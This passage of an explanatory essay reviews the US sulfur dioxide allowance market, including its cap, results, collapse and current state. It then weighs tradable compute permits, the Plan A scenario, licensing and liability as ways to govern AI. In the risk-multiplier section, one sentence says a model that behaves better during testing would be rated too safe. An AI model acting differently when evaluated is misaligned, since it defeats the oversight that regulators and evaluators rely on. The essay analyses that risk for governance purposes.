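Free allowances can also give companies a windfall. Using an allowance means giving up the chance to sell it, so a company in a competitive market will include the allowance's market price in what it charges customers, even if it got the allowance for free. This mattered less in 1990 because state regulators set electricity prices based on what utilities had spent.

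### How the government chose the cap

President Bush's advisers gave him three options: cutting emissions by 6, 8 or 10 million tons from their 1980 level. They looked for the "knee" of the cost curve, the point beyond which each extra ton would become much more expensive to cut. It seemed to be at about 7 or 8 million tons. Trading would allow deeper cuts before costs rose sharply, but nobody knew how much deeper.

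Bush chose 10 million. At a 2011 Harvard workshop, former officials and researchers recalled that the figure was attractive partly because it was in double digits and amounted to a 50% cut. It also matched what Canada and environmental groups wanted.

Schmalensee and Stavins note that nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different caps. Because the government mostly overlooked the health benefits, it probably set the cap too high. Without trading, it might have set an even higher one. Chan and colleagues doubt that the Bush administration would have backed a cut of 10 million tons, or that Congress would have passed it, if the system had been more expensive.

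### What the program achieved

Power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. Emissions per unit of coal power therefore fell by almost half. In 2007, emissions dropped below the permanent cap of 8.95 million tons, three years before it took effect. Compliance was nearly 100%.

Cheaper rail transport caused some of the early cuts, so the program wasn't responsible for the whole decline. Estimates of its cost savings range from 15% to 90%, depending on the alternative researchers compare it with.

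The two-plant example shows why the range is so wide. Trading is 25% cheaper than making both plants cut by the same amount. If the law required both to install scrubbers that captured 90% of their sulfur, they would spend about $26 million, so trading would look 77% cheaper. But the scrubbers would also remove 72,000 tons instead of 40,000. A large percentage saving may therefore be due more to a bad alternative than to companies trading well.

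### Trades that companies missed

At least at first, companies did not make all the trades that would have saved them money. Carlson and colleagues estimated that costs exceeded the lowest possible level by $280 million (51%) in 1995 and $339 million (59%) in 1996. The 1995 figures imply that companies spent about $830 million when $550 million would have been enough.

Utilities had little experience of the market, and some did not know whether state regulators would let them charge customers for allowances. If plant B could charge customers for a scrubber but not for allowances, its managers might spend $6 million on cutting 20,000 tons, even though trading would cost only $4.5 million. Some states also pushed utilities to keep burning local coal, until courts struck down those policies for interfering with interstate commerce.

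These estimates cover only the first two years, when companies were still learning. Schmalensee and Stavins cite later evidence that companies timed their cuts fairly efficiently by banking allowances. The missed trades are good reason to doubt the highest estimates of savings, but they don't show that a uniform rule would have been cheaper.

### Did trading concentrate pollution?

An allowance was valid anywhere in the program, but the damage from a ton of sulfur depended on where it landed. In the example, trading moves 10,000 tons of pollution from A to B. If B is upwind of a city or a sensitive lake, the people there could be worse off than under equal cuts.

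Northeastern states, downwind of the Midwest's coal plants, worried that trading would create pollution "hot spots", but studies found no significant ones. The biggest polluters could often cut most cheaply, so trading led many of them to cut the most. Plants also had to meet separate federal limits on local air pollution, however many allowances they held. One study found that low-income groups benefited slightly less than richer people, while minority groups benefited considerably more than average, probably because more of them lived in cities.

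There were no hot spots, but the cuts may not have happened in the best places. Schmalensee and Stavins cite research suggesting that the program could have done more good by adjusting trades for damage. If a ton from B did twice as much harm as a ton from A, for instance, B might need two allowances for every ton.

States could not easily fix this themselves. Suppose A's state ordered it to cut 35,000 tons instead of 30,000. A would have 5,000 more allowances to sell, and B would buy them and cut only 5,000 tons. The allowance price would fall to $150, and total pollution would stay the same.

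### How the market collapsed

By the late 1990s, evidence on fine particles clearly showed that sulfur emissions needed to fall further, but Title IV gave EPA no power to lower the cap. Chan and colleagues think Congress withheld that power partly because it distrusted the agency.

President George W. Bush asked Congress for a lower cap in 2002, but the bill died in committee in March 2005. Two months later, EPA tried to get a similar result through its Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to cut emissions by 70% from their 2003 level. Plants in the affected eastern states would have to surrender three allowances for each ton instead of one. Companies rushed to buy existing allowances because they could save them for the new system.

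The price passed $1,200 in 2005, partly because of the rule. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita also disrupted gas supplies, and damaged railroad tracks delayed low-sulfur coal from the West. Some utilities switched to dirtier eastern coal and needed more allowances.

The price then fell almost as quickly when fuel supplies recovered and EPA announced it would re-examine the rule. In June 2006 North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued. The states argued that the Clean Air Act made each state responsible for pollution that stopped another from meeting air quality standards. A national market could not ensure that each state controlled this pollution, since a plant upwind of North Carolina could buy allowances and keep polluting.

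On July 11, 2008, a federal appeals court struck down the rule, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. In December the court let the rule stay in force until EPA could replace it, but companies now knew that unlimited trading between states would end.

EPA issued the replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, in 2011. It set a limit for each state, restricted trading between states and used new allowances. By the time it took effect in 2015, after further litigation, the old market had collapsed.

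| When | Price of an allowance |
|---|---|
| Until 2003 | $200 or less |
| 2004 auction | $273 |
| 2005 auction | $703 |
| Peak in 2005 | More than $1,200 |
| 2006 auction | $860 |
| July 11, 2008 | $315, falling to $115 |
| 2009 auction | $70 |
| 2012 auction | $0.56 |
| 2025 auction | $0.01 |

The two plants show how state limits can destroy a national market. If A's state orders it to cut 35,000 tons and B's state orders it to cut 15,000, the plants together emit only 30,000 tons. They have 40,000 allowances, so neither needs to buy any, and the price falls to almost nothing.

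Pollution did not rise again when the market collapsed. Power plants emitted 5.1 million tons in 2010, far below the cap, partly because companies had already installed scrubbers to meet the 2005 rule. Emissions kept falling as other regulations took effect and gas and renewable energy replaced coal. But the country lost a cheap way to decide which plants should make the next cuts.

### The program today

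The sulfur trading program still exists, but its cap no longer limits plants' emissions. EPA's *Program Compliance* (2022) reports that plants emitted 935,750 tons in 2021 and had more than 71 million allowances left over, enough for about 76 years at the same rate even if the government never issued another. Every plant complied, which was easy with so many spare allowances.

In 2025 a single bidder, listed as "J. M.", bought all 250,000 allowances in the yearly auction for $2,500 (EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction*). Nobody bid in the next auction, on March 31, 2026 (EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction*).

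Coal plants' sulfur emissions have started rising again, growing by 18% in 2025, from about 597,000 to 705,000 tons (Reilly 2026, *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*). Experts attributed much of the increase to growing demand for electricity, including from data centers, and the Trump administration has also kept some coal plants open past their planned closing dates. It is weakening other pollution rules too. Without those rules, coal plants could emit more than twelve times as much as in 2025 before reaching the old cap, and even more by using banked allowances.

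The low price has also weakened the incentive to keep smokestack monitors working. Reilly reports that one Texas plant's recorded emissions rose from about 4,500 to 17,000 tons in 2025. Its owner blamed a broken monitor and the rule that makes plants report high substitute values for missing data. If that explains the whole increase, the plant had to surrender 12,500 extra allowances. At $300 each, they would have cost $3.75 million, but at the 2025 auction price they cost $125.

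### What would have kept the market working?

A lower cap would have kept allowances scarce. Congress could have let EPA adjust the cap as evidence on health and costs improved, but utilities build plants and scrubbers to last for decades and want to know the rules in advance. Chan and colleagues suggest that the law could have included a formula for changing the cap, which companies would find easier to predict than an agency's decisions.

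One such formula would use a minimum auction price. If allowances failed to sell at that price, that would mean cutting pollution was cheaper than expected, and the cap would automatically fall. The actual program requires EPA to sell to the highest bidder, and EPA (2026) confirms that the agency cannot set a minimum price. Withholding unsold allowances would not have been enough, since the auction offers only 250,000 a year and plants had about 8 million more new allowances than they needed in 2021.

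An adjustable cap might still have failed in court. *What Can We Learn from the End of the Grand Policy Experiment?* (Evans and Woodward, 2013) attributes the collapse to two weaknesses: sulfur does some of its damage locally, and parts of the Clean Air Act conflicted. A lower national cap would have reduced pollution overall, but a state could still have complained about a particular upwind plant. To prevent that, Congress would have had to decide how national trading fitted with each state's duty to its neighbors.

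A ton was an excellent unit for trading because it meant the same thing at every plant. Buyers did not have to investigate where an allowance came from, as they would have with a promise to cut pollution. But a ton emitted by one plant could do more harm than a ton emitted by another, and the states' lawsuit was about that difference.

The automatic fine worked well while the cap was binding. At $2,000 a ton, it exceeded even the 2005 peak allowance price, so buying allowances always cost less than cheating, provided monitors recorded the emissions. The fine hasn't changed the behavior of plants that have decades' worth of spare allowances.

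The market also depended on a single legal system. Congress created the allowances, one agency kept the accounts, and federal courts could overrule states that interfered with trade, so companies in Ohio and Georgia could trust the same allowances. But because the allowances existed only in law, one court decision could erase almost two thirds of their value in a day.

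## Would tradable permits work for AI?

Tradable permits could work for AI problems in which totals matter, such as how much electricity data centers use or how fast the world's stock of AI chips grows. They are a poor way to prevent a catastrophic training run, because one reckless developer could cause it even if all the others held back.

Three proposals from 2026 borrow the idea of cap-and-trade, but they cap different things. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) would limit the compute that developers can use for high-stakes training runs. A developer with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would limit the computation that companies use to run finished models, with the aim of saving energy and letting universities and small companies profit from being efficient.

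The third is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Governments would limit how fast computing power and robots multiply, and sell permits to build them.

| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cap covers | Compute for high-stakes training | Computation for running models | New AI chips and robots |
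| Main purpose | Safer frontier models | Energy savings and wider access | A slower, shared transition |
| How a company needs fewer permits | Better safeguards, or less training | More efficient models | Building less |

### Weighting permits by risk

In Christoph's scheme, a developer needs

permits = compute × risk multiplier

Independent evaluations of the developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse would determine the multiplier. In an example with invented figures, one permit covers 10²⁵ operations at a multiplier of 1, and the cap is 25 permits, which sell for $20 million each. Developers A and B each want to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, but B's safeguards are much worse.

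| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk multiplier | 0.5 | 2 |
| Permits needed | 5 | 20 |
| Cost | $100 million | $400 million |
| Multiplier after cutting risk by a fifth | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Saving from that improvement | $20 million | $80 million |

If the improvement costs $50 million, B will make it and A won't. That is the right result if the multipliers are accurate, because B's improvement removes four times as much risk.

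But B then has four permits to spare. If A buys them, it can train with another 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which brings the risk-weighted total back to 25. Under a fixed cap, better safeguards therefore allow more training at the same overall risk. To reduce the risk, the regulator would have to lower the cap as safeguards improved.

Christoph would enforce the cap with random audits and escalating penalties. If B trained without any permits and had a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to make buying permits cheaper.

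### When the multiplier is wrong

Now suppose evaluators give B a multiplier of 1 when it should be 2. B needs only 10 permits for its planned run, so it buys the other 10 and trains with twice the planned compute. Officially, 25 permits are in use, exactly the cap. But the true risk-weighted total is 45 (5 for A and 40 for B), which is 80% above the cap.

In general, the true total is

Σ (true multiplier ÷ assigned multiplier) × permits

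If evaluators underrate every developer's risk by half, the true total risk is double the cap. Random errors don't cancel out either, because each permit lets an underrated developer use more compute, so it can bid more for permits. Compute would tend to go to the companies whose dangers the evaluators had missed.

Large errors are likely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions on it directly. The multiplier is supposed to correct for this, but a model that behaves better during testing will get a multiplier that is too low.

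When a plant had no valid reading from its smokestack monitor, it had to report high values. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule. If the evidence put B's multiplier between 1 and 4, B would have to buy permits as if it were 4 until it could show that the true figure was lower. This would give B a reason to help evaluators, but only better tests could reveal a danger that the evaluators' existing tests miss.

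The market would also have very few traders. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. One of them could buy permits just to stop a rival from training. The highest bidder might also be the company most confident that its AI is safe, and that confidence could make it the least careful.

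### Rewarding efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi describe two common ways for governments to give out free allowances. One is grandfathering, which gives a company a fixed fraction of what it used in the past. If the fraction is 90%, a company that used 100 units gets 90, so wasteful companies start with more than efficient ones.

Under benchmarking, a company gets a standard number of allowances for each unit of output. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average query to a large language model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. If that were the benchmark, a company that needed only 6 × 10¹⁴ per query could sell a quarter of its allowances. But its allowances would grow with the number of queries it answered, so total computation could keep rising unless the government tightened the benchmark.

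The scheme could help or harm safety. Bornstein and Bedi worry that the cost of computing has left a few companies in control of powerful AI. Greater efficiency could spread that AI more widely, but it would also make AI cheaper for people who want to misuse it.

Their main example of efficiency is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed better algorithms when American export controls limited its access to chips. Christoph's permits would give every frontier developer a similar incentive, and so would encourage the gains in algorithmic efficiency that make a compute cap outdated.

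### Plan A's permits

Lifland, Dean and Larsen, who proposed the audits of companies' compute use, also co-wrote Plan A, a scenario in which robot and compute production can grow no more than fourfold a year. The US cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and as much computing power as 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Governments auction tradable permits, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that the United States gets 35% of compute and robots, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. Most of the permit revenue goes to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend", which starts at $45,000 per person in 2032.

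*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that this is equivalent to taxing capital and paying everyone a basic income. Permits would be somewhat harder to evade than a tax, because companies would have to buy them before building anything.

Plan A uses tradable permits to control the growth of chips and robots, and common rules to control dangerous training. *Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) describes a separate ceiling on AI capabilities, which the two countries would raise at the same rate.

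All of this requires far more monitoring than exists now. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing ones and move them into licensed data centers that the other government could inspect. Alexander says the team expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop and would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

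Plan A's authors don't expect governments to adopt it. 80,000 Hours reports their estimate as a 5–20% chance of Plan A "or something like it", while Hamamoto reports estimates of 3–15% from five of them. All five think the most likely outcome is a race at nearly full speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments do adopt Plan A.

### Objections to Plan A

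Many critics of Plan A reject its premise that superintelligence is coming soon. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, disagrees with them but accepts that anyone who rejects the premise should oppose the plan. Others say the United States or China would never agree to it. Mowshowitz replies that these critics should then look for an alternative.

The scenario has the American economy growing by about 50% in 2032, a forecast that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called close to "science fantasy", as Hamamoto reports. The permit revenue depends on that growth. At $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would cost $16 trillion, about half of what the US economy now produces in a year. If companies wanted far fewer robots, the cap wouldn't limit them and permits would be nearly worthless, like sulfur allowances today. The inspections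 and the ceiling on capabilities could still work.

Another objection is that Plan A lets too much computing power build up. At fourfold growth a year, there would be 64 times as much after three years, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume much faster than before. To address this, Plan A would make new data centers easy to destroy. China would build its data centers in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so either country could disable its rival's data centers without attacking the rival's territory. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz doubts that Canadian voters would accept this.

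In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader argued that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Others pointed out that Plan A is also meant to slow algorithmic progress. One commenter preferred the reverse of Plan A: heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years.

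Some critics fear that the monitoring would give governments too much power. Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the plan mainly covers specialized chips costing around $40,000 each, so it would hardly affect people buying phones and laptops. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement contains little beyond transparency. Once inspectors reveal a dangerous training method, bargaining power largely determines whether countries ban it. By contrast, a power plant emitting sulfur dioxide owed an allowance for each ton, no matter how influential its owner was.

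Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts the plan would work, because people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades governments to shut down frontier development.

### Can restraint offset recklessness?

Sulfur trading worked because the damage depended mainly on total emissions. If one plant emitted an extra 1,000 tons and another emitted 1,000 fewer, the total harm stayed about the same, apart from differences in where the sulfur fell.

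Small chances of catastrophe add up in a similar way. If each training run has an independent chance *p*ᵢ of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ)

If ten training runs each carry an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 9.6%. If one developer's risk doubles to 2% and another's falls to zero, the total is still about 9.6%. Developers could therefore, in theory, trade percentage points of risk, provided someone could measure the risk of each run.

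Developers can offset someone else's risk only by cutting their own, and careful developers have little to cut. Suppose nine careful developers each create a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and a tenth creates a 20% chance. The combined chance is 20.7%. If all nine careful developers stopped training, it would still be 20%.

A further problem with trading compute permits is that risk may not be proportional to compute. Suppose risk rises with the square of compute, and a run of 10²⁵ operations has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten such runs have a combined chance of about 0.1%. If one developer buys all the permits and does a single run of 10²⁶ operations, the chance is 1%, ten times as high for the same total compute. Ten smaller runs could also be riskier than one large run, since ten teams have more opportunities to make a mistake than one.

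This also affects how much cheating an agreement can tolerate. If power plants hid 1.5% of their sulfur emissions, the damage would be about 1.5% higher than the records implied. Plan A's rules for declaring chips imply a world total equivalent to about 280 million H100s, so hiding 1.5% would mean hiding the equivalent of about 4.2 million. Those chips could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 17 hours, assuming each H100 equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

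In practice, hidden chips would be scattered and much harder to use. Alexander reports that the team calculated a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the accuracy of that estimate depends on what the hidden chips can do, which we can't infer from their share of the total.

| Harm from AI | Does the total matter most? |
|---|---|
| Electricity use and carbon emissions | Yes, though strain on local power grids also matters |
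| Job losses from robots | Largely, since they depend on how many robots companies use |
| Faster progress in algorithms | Largely, if discoveries spread between companies |
| Everyday fraud | Partly, because small harms add up, but compute is a poor measure of them |
| Help with a biological weapon | No, because one success could be enough |
| Loss of control of a frontier system | No, because one system could cause the catastrophe |

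Tradable permits may be most useful for safety as a way to slow algorithmic progress. If every company's experiments add to shared knowledge, a cap on total research compute would slow the whole field, whichever company did the research. Plan A would bring the field closer to this condition by making research public. If companies kept their discoveries secret, one of them could buy most of the permits and pull ahead.

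### Licenses, standards and liability

Licenses suit decisions about particular training runs better than tradable permits do. Under Belfield's proposal, only developers who accept oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. A regulator that examines only a few training runs a year has less need for a market to find the cheapest cuts. It can also refuse to approve a run, whereas a permit system would let a dangerous developer proceed if it could afford the permits.

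Licensing still needs good tests and the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed American framework under which a government body would test models before release but couldn't block them. A developer could also go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. In practice, the Trump administration has regularly held back frontier models, but on unspecified criteria, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Developers can't prepare for the tests without knowing those criteria.

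Fixed standards work best for precautions that every developer should take, such as misuse filters for weapons questions. These filters add only about 1% to the compute a model needs, so companies would save little by trading the obligation. And if one company bought permits instead of running a filter, attackers could use its model.

The essay Keep the Future Human proposes a similarly unambiguous rule, with hard limits on the compute used to train a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules based on a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date, and favors regulating large developers as companies. Plan A's team has also suggested fixed rules as a first step inside the United States. According to Hamamoto, these could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers.

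Liability makes developers pay for the damage they cause and leaves them to find the cheapest precautions. It suits harms that victims can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) suggests that courts could also treat training compute as one sign of how risky a system was.

However, the threat of paying for damage is too weak to deter a company from risking a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected bill is only $10 billion. Bornstein and Bedi mention that companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety problems. This would guarantee some money for victims, but no company could deposit enough to cover a global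 disaster.

Permits work better where many companies contribute to a measurable total and some can reduce it at lower cost than others. Data centers' energy use fits that description better than frontier training does. If governments did use permits to slow the growth of compute, they could also set a limit on each training run that developers could not exceed by buying more permits, much like the local pollution limits on power plants.
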